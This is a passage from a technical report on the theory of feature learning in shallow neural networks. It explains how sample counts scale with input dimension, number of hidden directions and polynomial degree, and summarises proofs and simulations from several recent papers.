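where û is the average of yx over the training set and Ĉ is the average of yxxᵀ, with labels that average to zero. The numbers c₀ and c₁ are random and differ between neurons.

The û term moves all neurons along one line, as a linear part in Pₖ does. Without it, the weights after t steps are approximately exp(ηc₁tĈ)w(0), so a component along an eigenvector of Ĉ with eigenvalue λ grows as exp(ηc₁λt). Since c₁ is positive for some neurons and negative for others, the network as a whole can amplify eigenvectors with large eigenvalues of either sign. This is an advantage over the 2025 theorem's setting, where all output weights are positive.

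Neural low-degree filtering computes the outcome of this process instead of running gradient descent. It computes û and the eigenvectors of Ĉ with the largest absolute eigenvalues, projects the inputs onto these directions, and applies random features to the projected inputs. For a deeper network, it repeats these steps on the new features.

In this theory, a direction emerges when its correlation with the label exceeds the largest random error among all competing directions. For a unit vector w, this correlation is the absolute value of the average of y(w·x)². With isotropic inputs, the paper's general bound on the random error is about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. Setting the bound equal to a correlation of 1/√r gives n ≈ dr again. This calculation is not a proof, because the theorem behind the bound assumes a bounded kernel, and x·x′ is unbounded for Gaussian inputs.

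When r is fixed and the eigenvalues differ, a direction with eigenvalue λ takes about log(d)/λ time to emerge. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues conclude that the network learns the directions one after another, with a plateau before each. Their equation for a single neuron does not explain the whole sequence by itself, because under it almost every neuron eventually turns toward the direction with the largest eigenvalue. Learning the remaining directions requires stopping training earlier or subtracting from the labels what the network has already learned.

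A hidden feature that is a polynomial of degree q in the inputs has about d^q/q! coefficients instead of d, so r of them should need on the order of d^q·r examples. For q = 2 and r below √d, the paper proves that the label-weighted matrix of random features contains the correct signal if n is well above d²r and there are enough random features. The proof restricts the matrix to the true hidden features, so it does not show that the leading eigenvectors recover them. In simulations with r ≈ √d and d between 80 and 140, the overlap rose and the test error dropped near n = d^2.5, as predicted, which is 100,000 examples for ten hidden features at d = 100.

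Not every feature-learning method achieves the lower sample count. A recursive feature machine fits a kernel predictor, then uses its gradients to find important directions. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues find that, for a quadratic multi-index target, this method cannot recover the feature subspace with far fewer than d² examples. This agrees with the degree rule, because the initial kernel fit misses the quadratic part below d² examples. Neural low-degree filtering weights the inputs directly by the labels, so it does not need a kernel fit.

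### Many features of equal or unequal strength

The factor 1/√r also appears when a network trains on one example at a time. In *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024), Oko and colleagues consider a sum of M functions, each of one hidden variable, divided by √M, where M corresponds to r. If the hidden directions are perpendicular, a part of degree i pushes a neuron toward the direction vₘ with a strength proportional to κₘ^(i−1)/√M, where κₘ is the neuron's component along vₘ.

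In the earlier calculation for online SGD, dividing the signal by √M divides the progress per example by M. A neuron therefore needs about M times as many examples as it would for a single direction, or roughly M·d·log d if the lowest degree p is 2 and M·d^(p−1) if p is 3 or more. For quadratic targets, the number of examples is again d·r up to a logarithmic factor.

The degree also affects which directions a neuron learns. When the quadratic parts are equally strong, a neuron keeps its initial mixture of directions. For degree i = 3 or more, larger components grow at a higher relative rate, so a neuron tends to align with a single hidden direction.

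Defilippis, Krzakala and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models*, study sums of the form

y = a₁g₁(z₁) + a₂g₂(z₂) + … + aᵣgᵣ(zᵣ) + noise,

where the strength aₖ falls as k^(−γ) and the squares of the strengths add up to 1. In this paper, "hierarchical" refers to the order of importance and not to a composition of functions. Ren and colleagues (2025) and Ben Arous and colleagues (2025) had already analysed online SGD for such targets. The latter paper concentrated on networks with a quadratic activation and treated training as a process in continuous time.

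Defilippis and colleagues instead fix the training set and ask how well any method could recover the directions from it. They prove that a spectral method begins to detect the i-th direction when n reaches the order of i^(2γ)·d. The comparison of signal and noise explains this result. The i-th eigenvalue is proportional to aᵢ and the noise is about √(d/n), so the direction becomes visible when n exceeds d/aᵢ². If all r strengths equal 1/√r, the same formula gives d·r. For d = 10,000 and r = 100, leaving out constant factors, the required numbers of examples are:

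| Hidden direction | Equal strengths | Strengths falling as 1/k (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10th | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100th | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

With equal strengths, all directions appear together. With γ = 1, the network finds the first direction with a hundredth of the data needed in the equal-strength case, but needs a hundred times as much as in that case to find the last. The parameter count is the same in both cases, so this difference cannot be predicted from it. The delay matters less than it may seem, because the 100th direction contributes only a ten-thousandth as much variance to the label as the first. In general, the formula gives about d·r^(2γ) examples for finding all r directions if γ is above 1/2, and about d·r if γ is below 1/2, where the strengths are more nearly equal.

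Defilippis and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on the resulting error rates for these targets, even with unlimited computation, whereas parameter counting only suggests such a lower bound. Their spectral method does not require knowing the functions gₖ or the exponent γ, and they interpret it as gradient descent with very small steps on a modified loss.

The main result of Defilippis and colleagues assumes that every gₖ is even and has a nonzero quadratic part. Evenness rules out linear terms, which would reveal some directions much earlier. If the quadratic parts vanish but the generative exponent is still 2, the noise sensitivity exponent determines the rates for efficient algorithms. Their analysis also keeps the number of directions fixed while d tends to infinity and only then lets that number grow, whereas part (i) of the 2025 theorem lets r and d grow together but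 requires equal weights.

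## How the trained first layer becomes a set of random features of the reduced variables

Any first-layer matrix W splits into a part inside the feature subspace and a part outside it:

W = Z₁W∗ + Z₂, with Z₁ = WW∗ᵀ.

Row i of the p × r matrix Z₁ holds neuron i's components along the r hidden directions. Row i of the p × d matrix Z₂ holds the rest of the neuron's weights, which are perpendicular to the subspace. Since W∗x = z, the neurons compute

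σ(Wx) = σ(Z₁z + Z₃), where Z₃ = Z₂x.

This holds both before and after training, but training changes the sizes of the two parts. With d = 10,000 and r = 100, an untrained neuron of length one has a row of length 0.1 in Z₁ and 0.995 in Z₂, so its output depends mostly on variables unrelated to the label. Under part (i) of the 2025 theorem, the rows of Z₁ grow to a length close to one.

Training lengthens these rows but keeps their random initial directions, provided the quadratic part of the target is equally strong in every hidden direction. In the detailed version of their theorem, Dandi and colleagues show that, conditional on the training batches, the trained neurons are independent draws from a single distribution. No neuron's component along any one hidden direction is larger than order 1/√r, up to logarithmic factors. The network therefore has p random features of the r variables in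 z, plus the disturbance Z₃.

### What the leftover part does

For Gaussian inputs, Z₃ is independent of z. It adds Gaussian noise of variance 1 − m² inside σ for a neuron of length one with overlap m. This noise changes with every input, so it does not act like a bias, which is constant.

The unit vector û, with r entries, gives the neuron's direction within the subspace. Averaging over the noise turns each term cₖHeₖ of the activation function into cₖm^k Heₖ(û·z). The cubic term is therefore scaled by m³, which leaves 73 per cent of its size at m = 0.9, 12.5 per cent at m = 0.5 and 0.1 per cent at the untrained value m = 0.1.

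When the noise differs between neurons, a wide network can average it out, but the smaller coefficients still cost samples. Leaving out a constant that depends on the activation function, the kernel's eigenvalue for a typical polynomial of degree k in z is

ρₖ ≈ k!(m²/r)^k.

Before training, m² is about r/d, so the eigenvalue is about k!/d^k, the same as for ordinary random features in d variables. Once m stays above a positive constant, the eigenvalue is of order 1/r^k. A squared overlap of 0.5 instead of 1 makes the cubic eigenvalue eight times smaller, so the output layer needs roughly eight times as many samples. Weak recovery is therefore enough for the improved scaling in r, and strong recovery only improves the constant.

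A leftover shared by all neurons is more harmful. It arises after one large step on a target with a linear part, because all neurons receive the same estimated direction, including its error. No choice of output weights can average this error out, which is consistent with the test error of order d/n that Ba and colleagues found. In the 2025 theorem, by contrast, each neuron's leftover stays close to a rescaled copy of the part of its initial weights that lies outside the subspace, so the leftovers of different neurons are nearly independent.

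### Removing the leftover with weight decay

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can remove the part outside the subspace. Mousavi-Hosseini, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks Efficiently Learn Low-Dimensional Representations with SGD*, add λ/2 times the sum of the squared first-layer weights to the loss. Using Stein's lemma, they show that the gradient of the expected loss then has the form

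(A + λI)W + BW∗,

where A is a p × p matrix and B is a p × r matrix, both of which depend on the current weights. The second term lies in the feature subspace, so a gradient step of size η changes the leftover to

(I − η(A + λI))Z₂.

If λ is large enough to make every eigenvalue of A + λI positive, small steps shrink Z₂ toward zero.

With one new example per step, gradient noise keeps adding to the leftover. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues proved that its typical length per neuron still falls to ε after about d/ε² examples, for a network of any width. At d = 10,000, reaching 0.1 takes on the order of a million examples. After T examples, replacing the first-layer matrix with one of rank r changes the test error by only about √(d/T). The gap between training and test error is about √(dr/T) for any number of neurons, so it is small when T is well above dr.

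A small component of the weights outside the subspace does not prove that the network has learned the hidden directions, because zero weights also lie in the subspace. The paper guarantees learning only for networks with the activation max(0, u) trained on single-index targets with a monotonic link function, which have a linear part.

The 2025 theorem uses no weight decay. Instead, rescaling the neurons after every step shrinks the outside part as the inside part grows.

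### The subspace without its rows

If all the weights a∗ᵢ are equal, the quadratic part of the target is proportional to

He₂(z₁) + … + He₂(zᵣ) = |z|² − r.

Rotating z leaves this expression unchanged. The expression identifies the relevant r-dimensional space but contains no information about the individual rows of W∗.

Higher-degree parts can contain this information. Take a neuron lying entirely in the subspace, with components m₁, …, mᵣ whose squares sum to 1. Its correlation with the sum of Heₖ(zᵢ) is proportional to m₁^k + … + mᵣ^k. For k = 2, this sum equals 1 for every such neuron. For k = 4, it is 1 if the neuron points along a single row, but only about 3/r, or 0.03 at r = 100, if it points in a random direction. Aligning with a row could therefore raise the correlation about thirtyfold, but the gradient that turns the neuron toward the row is weak at first. In the 2025 theorem,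 first-layer training ends after on the order of log d steps, while the quadratic part still dominates.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, follow the training beyond this point. Their target is σ(z₁) + … + σ(zᵣ), where σ is an even function such as |u|, and their network uses the same σ. The squared length of a neuron's first-layer vector also serves as its output weight. They train on the squared loss with weight decay, starting from weights of ordinary size, in the continuous-time version of gradient descent with a small modification. They proved that the network fits the target in this order, with times given up to logarithmic factors:

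- the mean, at a time of about 1/r;
- the quadratic part, at a time of order one, as the weights move from irrelevant directions into the feature subspace;
- the parts of degree 4 and above, at a time of about r, as weight moves from neurons spread over the subspace to neurons aligned with single rows.

Ordinary gradient descent went through the same stages in a simulation with d = 100, r = 20, 250 neurons and 50,000 examples. The theorem requires at least d³ neurons, slightly more than d³ examples, and an r roughly between log²d and log³d. Zhou and colleagues do not consider these requirements optimal.

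In that setting, the first layer can be described as random features of z after the network has found the subspace and before its neurons align with rows. Alignment takes about r times as long as finding the subspace. Afterwards, groups of aligned neurons reproduce the target, so the output layer does not need to fit a general polynomial in r variables.

This advantage depends on the target being a sum of functions of single variables. If every neuron depends on only one of the zᵢ, a weighted sum of neurons cannot fit z₁z₂, but neurons spread over the subspace can. For a target such as |z|², no set of rows is special, because rotating the rows leaves the target unchanged.

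### How neurons separate

The loss function affects whether neurons can separate. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, study a target that is the sum of two neurons with the ReLU activation, max(0, u). The target's weight vectors v₁ and v₂ have length one and are at most 90 degrees apart. A network of two ReLU neurons trains on unlimited data, starting from small weights. Both neurons first turn toward the bisector, v₁ + v₂. From typical starting weights, they later separate, and each approaches one of the target's vectors.

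The correlation loss, −y·f(x), cannot produce this split. Li and colleagues proved that when the weight vectors have length one, its only minimum places every neuron on the bisector. The same holds for wider networks and for any number of target vectors at equal angles of up to 90 degrees, except that the neurons align with the average direction of the targets. Under the squared loss, the neurons also interact through their combined output. Every stationary point with two nonzero neurons then either reproduces the target or is a saddle, from which the loss can still fall.

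The 2025 theorem also uses the correlation loss, but its conditions remove the linear signal that would pull the neurons together, so they remain spread over the subspace.

### Why even coverage matters

Suppose every neuron's component along z₁ is half its normal size. The term z₁³ then enters the cubic features with an eighth of its normal coefficient, and the eigenvalue for this term falls by a factor of about 64. Learning the term takes correspondingly more samples, even though the first layer has found the direction.

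Damian and colleagues include this effect in their bound through a number they call κ, which this report writes as χ because κ already denotes the sample exponent. It equals 1/√r divided by the smallest absolute value of the nonzero eigenvalues of the target's average Hessian H. If these r eigenvalues are all 1/√r, then χ = 1.

After training the first layer on one dataset and refitting the output layer on N new examples, the mean absolute error exceeds the noise level by at most about

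√(r^q χ^(2q)/min(p, N)) + N^(−1/4),

up to constant and logarithmic factors. Halving the smallest eigenvalue doubles χ, so the first term requires 4^q times as many new examples and neurons, or 64 times as many for a cubic target. The first stage needs about d²χ²r examples. The theorem also requires d to be at least about χr^(3/2), which allows r to grow up to roughly d^(2/3) when coverage is even.

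The bound has to hold for every polynomial of degree q in z, but for a particular target, a poorly covered direction may contribute so little to the label that missing it does not matter.

### Unequal and negative weights

When the weights a∗ᵢ differ, each small step multiplies a neuron's i-th component by about 1 + ηca∗ᵢ, where c is the constant from the drift equation, and these factors compound over many steps. A single large step that replaces the neuron's weights with Hw, as in the 2022 algorithm, multiplies the component by a∗ᵢ only once, up to a common factor. The table compares the two methods for a neuron whose components start out equal. Sizes are relative to a component with a∗ᵢ = 1, and the small steps continue until that component has grown tenfold.

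| Weight a∗ᵢ | Many small steps | One large step |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.01 | −1 |

Small steps concentrate each neuron on the directions with the largest positive weights. Directions with negative weights shrink, unless some neurons have negative output weights, which reverse the signs. One large step needs a much larger batch but distorts the neuron less, and a negative weight then only flips the sign of a component.

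In the general definition of the hierarchical target, the a∗ᵢ are Gaussian, so about half are negative and about eight in 100 lie between −0.1 and 0.1. When all terms use the same polynomial Pₖ, the terms with these small weights contribute only about 0.03% of the variance of h∗. A network that does not learn these terms can still fit most of the target, even though χ is very large.

Equal weights simplify the proof because the distribution of the rows of Z₁ then has no preferred direction within the subspace. The eigenfunctions of the new kernel within the subspace are therefore known to be functions of |z| multiplied by polynomials in the direction of z. Unequal weights break this symmetry, and Dandi and colleagues say the main obstacle to allowing more general weights is that their proof relies on a fixed set of eigenfunctions.

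The same symmetry makes some functions unusually easy to fit. For a given z, the neurons' weighted sums û·z have a typical size of |z|/√r, so |z|² can be estimated from the network's average response. A polynomial of degree k in |z|² has degree 2k in z, but about r^k samples are enough to fit it, instead of r^(2k). For example, the quadratic target |z|² − r needs only about r samples in the second stage. Dandi and colleagues believe this reduction is an artefact of the equal weights.

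### The degree rule in r variables

When the rows of Z₁ are evenly spread, the output fit follows the degree rule with r in place of d. About r^q samples and r^q neurons, each times a small power of d, are enough to fit the part of the target up to degree q in z. At d = 10,000 and r = 100, the number of possible cubic terms falls from 167 billion to 171,700, and the required width falls from about d³ = 10¹² neurons to about r³ = 10⁶.

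The activation function must still contain every degree up to q. Averaging over the noise from Z₃ only shrinks coefficients that are already present, so it cannot add the odd degrees that max(0, u) lacks. Damian and colleagues solve this by drawing biases from a standard Gaussian after the first-layer step.

They also point out that r^q is the best possible scaling for arbitrary polynomials of degree q, even when the subspace is known. A method designed for a narrower class can do better. For example, a sum of r cubic polynomials, each in one known variable, has about 3r coefficients, while a general cubic in r variables has about r³/6.

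### Fixed r and the approximation question

When r is fixed, r^q is a constant, so the number of samples and neurons needed in the second stage does not grow with d. It remains to show that a finite number of trained neurons can approximate any target on the subspace.

In 2023, Dandi and colleagues conjectured that if the first layer has learned the whole feature subspace, then for every δ > 0 there is a number p₀, independent of d, such that for any network with at least p₀ neurons, some choice of bounded output weights brings the mean squared error below δ in the limit. If the first layer has learned only some directions, the conjecture is the same except that the error is measured against the best prediction of the target from those directions.

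The standard theorem that two-layer networks can approximate any continuous function is not enough here, because it allows a free choice of the first-layer weights, whereas these weights come from random starting values and gradient steps. According to Dandi and colleagues, a proof has to show that the neurons spread sufficiently over the learned subspace and that random features with the given activation can approximate general functions there. They suggest Rudi and Rosasco's results on random features in a fixed dimension as a starting point.

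The 2022 theorem by Damian and colleagues proves the conjecture for the activation max(0, u) with random biases, when the target is a polynomial and the network has learned its whole subspace. Without the biases, no number of such neurons could approximate He₃(z₁), so the conjecture cannot hold for every activation function.

If all neurons share the same error in the learned direction, as they do after one step on a target with a linear part, adding neurons does not remove it. The test error can then tend to zero only if the batch size n grows faster than d.

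### From the three-layer theorem to a two-layer fit

Part (ii) of the 2025 theorem comes closest to a proof for the output fit when r grows. It concerns the three-layer network w₃·σ(W₂σ(W₁x)). After training W₁, the algorithm sets W₂ to zero and computes the gradient with respect to W₂ on a new batch of slightly more than r^k examples, where k is the degree of Pₖ. It then multiplies this gradient by the inverse of the features' sample covariance matrix, which is called preconditioning, and takes one step.

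Let φ(x) = σ(W₁x) be the list of p features, and let F be the n × p matrix of their values on the batch. After the step, each second-layer neuron receives a constant multiple of

φ(x)ᵀ(FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀy

as its weighted sum. This is the least-squares prediction of the label from the features, which is also what a two-layer network computes after fitting its output weights. The theorem uses more neurons than samples, so FᵀF has no ordinary inverse, and a ridge penalty is needed to make the formula well defined. Without preconditioning, Dandi and colleagues expect a single step to need about r^(2k) examples.

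Their analysis of the step therefore applies to a two-layer fit on the same features. It shows that F has on the order of r^k informative singular values, while the rest of the matrix behaves like an additional ridge penalty, as in the proof for untrained features. The fit can also capture some functions of the d − r irrelevant variables. A function of degree a in z and degree b in those variables needs about r^a d^b samples. If r = √d, a batch of slightly more than r³ = d^1.5 examples is enough to learn linear functions of the irrelevant variables, but learning them does not improve the fit because the target contains none.

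Under the theorem's conditions, the prediction is μ₁h∗ plus an error of order 1/√r, where μ₁ is the average slope of g∗. In a three-layer network, this completes the second stage, because the last layer can then learn g∗ as a function of h∗ alone. A two-layer network has no further layer, so its prediction stays proportional to h∗. Suppose k = 3, h∗ has variance 1 and g∗(h) = h + He₄(h)/√24. The two terms of g∗ then have equal variance. A two-layer network with slightly more than r³ samples fits only the first term, so about half of the label's variance remains unexplained.

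For this to become a theorem about two-layer networks, σ itself would have to satisfy the conditions that the 2025 theorem places on the linear and quadratic parts of σ(σ(u)), because a two-layer network uses σ both to train the first layer and to compute the features. For equal weights, most of the rest of the argument already exists. It still requires a new batch to fit the output layer, although reusing the same examples for every layer did not substantially change the test error in the paper's three-layer simulations.

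## The total sample count, worked through and simulated

Finding the feature subspace takes about d·r samples, and fitting the part of the target up to degree k in the reduced variables takes about r^k. The sum of these is at most twice the larger one, so, leaving out constants and logarithms, a two-layer network needs

n ≈ max(d·r, r^k)

samples and at least about r^k neurons. Random features of the original inputs need about d^k of each. With r = d^ε, the network's sample exponent is the larger of 1 + ε and kε, while random features have the exponent k.

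For a quadratic fit, finding the subspace always needs more samples than fitting the output, because r is smaller than d. For a cubic fit, the two stages need the same number at r = √d, and the output fit needs more when r is larger. In general, the crossover is at r^(k−1) = d. The advantage of fitting in z rather than x shrinks as r approaches d. If half of all directions matter, a cubic fit in z needs only eight times fewer samples than one in x.

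Like the count d·r, the formula assumes that the target's quadratic part is about equally strong in every hidden direction.

### Two reasons for the error to drop

The effective dimension drops from d to r only once, when n passes d·r, and this can lower the test error of a two-layer network. The error can also fall whenever n passes another power of r, because the network can then fit a higher degree in the variables it already has.

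Both can happen at the same n. With slightly more than d·r samples, the output layer can fit every degree up to (1 + ε)/ε, rounded down. The sample counts in this table are for d = 10,000.

| r | Dimension drops at | Highest degree fitted at that point | Next degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (ε = 1/4) | κ = 1.25, or 10⁵ samples | 5 | 6, at κ = 1.5 |
| 100 (ε = 1/2) | κ = 1.5, or 10⁶ samples | 3 | 4, at κ = 2 |
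| 1,000 (ε = 3/4) | κ = 1.75, or 10⁷ samples | 2 | 3, at κ = 2.25 |

With 1,000 hidden directions, the network learns the quadratic and cubic parts of a target at separate sample counts, but with ten it learns them together. If the number of hidden directions r stays fixed as the input dimension d grows, the network learns all degrees when the sample count n is of order d. The error drops only at degrees that the target contains.

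### The tanh example

The running example is tanh(h∗), with h∗ = a∗·(He₂ + He₃)(W∗x)/√r and r = √d. We find its degrees in z by expanding tanh in Hermite polynomials of h∗ and then working out which degrees in z each polynomial contains.

For simplicity, set all the weights to 1. Divide h∗ by its standard deviation to get a variable h with variance 1, and let P be He₂ + He₃ divided by the same number. Then

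h² = (1/r) Σᵢ P(zᵢ)² + (1/r) Σᵢ≠ⱼ P(zᵢ)P(zⱼ).

The first sum is an average of r independent terms with mean 1, so it equals 1 up to an error of order 1/√r. Subtracting 1 from both sides shows that He₂(h) is close to the second sum, where every product P(zᵢ)P(zⱼ) has degree at least 2 + 2 = 4. Similarly, He₃(h) is close to a sum of products of three different variables, which have degree at least 6.

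The proof in *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) relies on a similar rule. In the expansion of a power of a sum of degree-k features, every term that contains two different features to the first power has Hermite degree at least 2k. Dandi and colleagues derive that the hierarchical target's information exponent with respect to z is the product of the information exponents of g∗ and Pₖ. For the tanh example, this is 1 × 2 = 2.

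Since tanh is odd, it has no He₂(h) part. Up to terms of order 1/√r, the target therefore has parts of degree 2, 3 and 6, but none of degree 4 or 5. The quadratic and cubic parts come from h∗ itself.

A kernel method needs about d² samples for the quadratic part and d³ for the cubic part. A two-layer network finds the subspace with d·r = d^1.5 samples, and fitting a cubic in z also takes r³ = d^1.5. The network therefore learns both the quadratic and cubic parts at κ = 1.5. It needs r⁶ = d³ samples for the degree-6 part.

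For d = 10,000 and r = 100, both d·r and r³ equal one million. One million samples are enough to determine the coefficients of the 171,700 cubic terms in z, but too few for the cubic terms in x, of which there are about 167,000 per sample.

### How much of the target each method can fit

The thresholds do not show how much the error falls at each step. With equal weights, h∗ has variance 2 + 6 = 8. If we treat h∗ as Gaussian, numerical integration shows that its best multiple explains about 79 per cent of the variance of tanh(h∗). A quarter of that share comes from the quadratic part of h∗ and the rest from the cubic part. The table shows the share of variance each method explains in the limit of large d, with the sample counts for d = 10,000.

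| Samples well above | Random features of x | Two-layer network | Three-layer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| d^1.5 = 10⁶ | 0% | 79% | 100% |
| d² = 10⁸ | 20% | 79% | 100% |
| d³ = 10¹² | 79% | 79% | 100% |

The two-layer network gains almost nothing at d³ = r⁶ samples. The He₃(h) part of the target carries another 11 per cent of the variance, but only 1/64 of that has degree 6, because a degree-6 term needs the quadratic term from all three factors. Most of the He₃(h) part has degree 8 or 9, which takes r⁸ = d⁴ or r⁹ = d^4.5 samples to learn.

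Dandi and colleagues give the general rule that if g∗ is a polynomial of degree m, a two-layer network needs about r^(km) samples and as many neurons to fit the whole target. For k = m = 3 and r = 100, that is 10¹⁸ of each. Since tanh is not a polynomial, no fixed power of d is enough to fit the whole target.

Logarithmic factors can also matter at this size. In the earlier example of first-layer training, a neuron took sixteen steps to reach an overlap of 0.9. With a new batch of a million examples at every step, that would use 16 million examples, which would raise κ from 1.5 to 1.8 but is still only about a sixth of d².

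### What a third layer adds

With a third layer, the network can compute h∗ in its second hidden layer, so the output layer only has to fit g∗, a function of one variable. Learning h∗ takes about r^k samples, because it is a polynomial of degree k in z. Any number of samples that grows with d, however slowly, is then enough to fit g∗. The total is again max(d·r, r^k), but now for the whole target instead of its part up to degree k. If r is fixed, this does not improve the power of d, because a two-layer network already needs only about d samples.

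An earlier paper, *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023), shows that the second hidden layer can learn a nonlinear feature even if the first layer stays random. The target has the form g∗(xᵀAx), where A is a d × d matrix. The training algorithm takes one gradient step on the second layer, then fits the output weights on new data. After the step, each neuron in the second hidden layer is approximately a function of xᵀAx alone.

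The method needs about d⁴ samples regardless of the degree of the polynomial g∗, whereas in earlier guarantees for two-layer networks the exponent of d grew with the degree. The exponent 4 is high compared with 1.5 in the tanh example, partly because the first layer is untrained, so the second layer receives features that depend on all d inputs.

Nichani and colleagues also proved that, for a suitable A, a two-layer network can approximate max(0, xᵀAx) well only if its width or its weights grow faster than any power of d. The limit on two-layer networks in the tanh example is less well supported because it depends on the assumption that the trained first layer acts as random features of z. That assumption would fail if neurons aligned with individual rows of W∗.

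### Test error in simulations

The main theorem on the hierarchical target does not cover the tanh example, but Dandi and colleagues simulated a version of the example with r = √d and the target tanh(3h∗). The factor 3 brings tanh closer to a step function. In the calculation above, it lowers the share of variance that a multiple of h∗ can explain from 79 to 69 per cent, which leaves more for a third layer to explain.

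They plotted test error against κ for a kernel method, a two-layer network and a three-layer network. Each point is the median of 20 runs with different random seeds, and they tuned the ridge penalties separately for each κ.

The kernel was (x·x′)² + x·x′ + c, which is as good as any kernel for this target when n is at most of order d². It did no better than a random guess until n reached about d²/2, where the error also peaked, as expected. With more samples, the error approached that of the best quadratic approximation to the target, which is the theoretical limit for kernels in this range.

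The two-layer network's error began to fall near κ = 1.5 and dropped below the kernel's limit. No quadratic polynomial can reach an error that low, so the network had also learned some of the cubic part, with far fewer than the d³ samples a kernel would need. Its error did not fall below that of the best quartic approximation. This agrees with the degree rule in r variables, because the largest runs had n and p of order d² = r⁴.

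The three-layer network also started to learn near κ = 1.5, and its error fell below the quartic limit. Its first hidden layer had 25 times as many neurons as the two-layer network, and its second had another 600, so some of the gap between the two curves could come from width instead of depth. The comparison with the quartic limit is better evidence for an effect of depth, because that limit does not depend on the size of the two-layer network used in the runs.

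### Training closer to ordinary practice

These runs dropped many of the theorem's special steps. In layerwise training, the first layer took about 15 log d gradient steps, without rescaling the neurons to length one. The second layer then took about 5d^1.5 steps on a single batch, in place of the theorem's one preconditioned step.

The features' eigenvalues for the part of degree k in z are of order 1/r^k, so gradient descent without preconditioning needs about r^k steps to fit that part, or d^1.5 in the example. With a new batch at every step, the total would be r^(2k) examples, or d³. If every step reuses the same batch, the extra steps need no new data.

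Training all three layers jointly for about 5d^1.5 steps did not change the test error much, and neither did using the same examples for every layer. Keeping the later layers' current weights instead of resetting them after training the first layer also made no substantial difference. Dandi and colleagues conclude that the reduction in dimension does not depend on the theorem's training procedure. There is little reason to expect a large benefit from reusing data for this target, because reuse helps most when the information exponent is high, and here it is only 2.

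### Overlaps in the trained networks

A low test error is only indirect evidence that the first layer has found the subspace, so Dandi and colleagues also measured overlaps, though only in three-layer networks. For the first layer, they computed how much of the weight matrix lies along the rows of W∗. For the second hidden layer, they used 1,000 random inputs to estimate the correlation between h∗ and the weighted sums that the layer's neurons receive.

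Both overlaps rose near κ = 1.5 with either layerwise or joint training. The first-layer weights had a substantial component in the feature subspace but did not lie entirely in it. This partial alignment is weaker than the theorem's conclusion, but it is enough for the improved scaling in r.

In runs at two fixed sample sizes, the overlaps stayed at the level of random weights throughout training at κ = 1.2 but grew far above it at κ = 2. The failure at κ = 1.2 was therefore not just due to stopping too early, at least within the number of steps used.

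The example cannot separate the two reasons for a drop in the error, because d·r and r³ are equal when r = √d. The first-layer overlap, the second-layer overlap and the cubic fit should all change at κ = 1.5, as they did. A target with r = d^(3/4) would be a stronger test, because a two-layer network should learn the target's quadratic part at κ = 1.75 and its cubic part only at κ = 2.25.

Further runs with targets that depend on several sums h₁, h₂, … showed why the condition on the information exponent matters. By the product rule, a target such as sign(h₁h₂h₃) has an information exponent of 3 × 2 = 6 in z. It therefore lacks the quadratic signal that turns the first-layer weights, no matter how large the sample count d·r is. Dandi and colleagues expect that reusing batches would relax this condition by replacing the information exponent with the generative exponent.

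### What small simulations can show

Dandi and colleagues describe the dimensions in their simulations as rather low. With d = 100 and r = 10, for example, one thousand samples correspond to κ = 1.5 and ten thousand to κ = 2, and doubling the number of samples raises κ by 0.15. A threshold at 2d^1.5 would look the same as one at d^1.65, and the kernel's threshold of d²/2 would appear at κ = 1.85 instead of 2.

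A change near κ = 1.5 at a single small d is therefore consistent with the predicted exponent but does not establish it. A direct test would repeat the runs at several values of d and check whether the curves approach a common threshold when plotted against κ. The change would still be gradual at moderate d, since the theory predicts a sharp jump only in the limit of large d.

The target also separates less cleanly into degrees when r is small, because the neglected terms are of order 1/√r, which is 0.32 for ten hidden variables and 0.1 for a hundred. With ten variables, tanh(h∗) can have noticeable parts of degree 4 and 5, so the quartic limit in the simulations may lie below the error of the best cubic approximation. The two are equal in the limit of large r.

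The ranking of the methods depends less on these details. The two-layer network learned from fewer samples than the kernel and beat the best quadratic approximation, and the three-layer network beat the best quartic one. These comparisons don't require knowing the exact exponent.

Much larger simulations would take a lot of compute. At d = 10,000 and r = 100, a first layer of r³ neurons would have a million neurons with 10,000 weights each, or ten billion weights in total.

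## What the network learns when it has found only part of the subspace

If a target has a linear part, one gradient step with a batch of about d examples finds only one direction, however many the target has. The output layer must then fit the target using a first layer that misses part of the feature subspace, and how much it can fit depends mainly on the number of neurons. A narrow network can use only the directions it has found, while a network with about d neurons can also fit a term such as z₁z₂ after finding only z₁.

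Below, r stays fixed as d grows. U is the part of the feature subspace that the first layer has found, and P_U x is the projection of the input x onto U.

### A bounded number of neurons

Dandi and colleagues settled the narrow case in Proposition 1 of their 2023 paper. Suppose that the number of neurons p and the output weights stay bounded as d grows, and that every neuron's components along the hidden directions outside U tend to zero. Then, for any choice of output weights,

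E[(f∗(x) − f(x))²] ≥ E[Var(f∗(x) | P_U x)] − o(1),

where o(1) stands for a term that tends to zero. The expectation on the right is the variance left in the target after fixing P_U x. The best predictor that uses only P_U x is the average of the target given P_U x, and its error equals this variance. A narrow network therefore cannot beat that average, even with unlimited data.

The result holds because a few neurons with vanishing components along the missing directions produce an output that hardly depends on those directions. The output can still depend on the d − r irrelevant variables, but these variables are independent of the target and cannot improve the prediction.

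If the network has found only z₁, its best prediction for the target z₁ + z₁z₂ is z₁, which leaves half of the target's variance unexplained. The same is true for z₁ + z₂z₃. For f₊ = √2 s + s² + t², a network that has found only s can't explain the t² term, which accounts for a third of the variance.

The argument fails for wide networks. An untrained neuron has a component of about 1/√d along z₂, which is negligible by itself. But the output layer can give positive weights to the neurons whose component is positive and negative weights to the others. Across d neurons, the small components then add up to a contribution of order one.

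### Any function along U, polynomials in the other directions

Dandi and colleagues expect a wide network to act along U like a random-feature model in a fixed number of variables, which can learn any function if its neurons are varied enough. In the other directions, they expect it to still act like a random-feature model in about d variables, so the degree rule limits it to low-degree polynomials.

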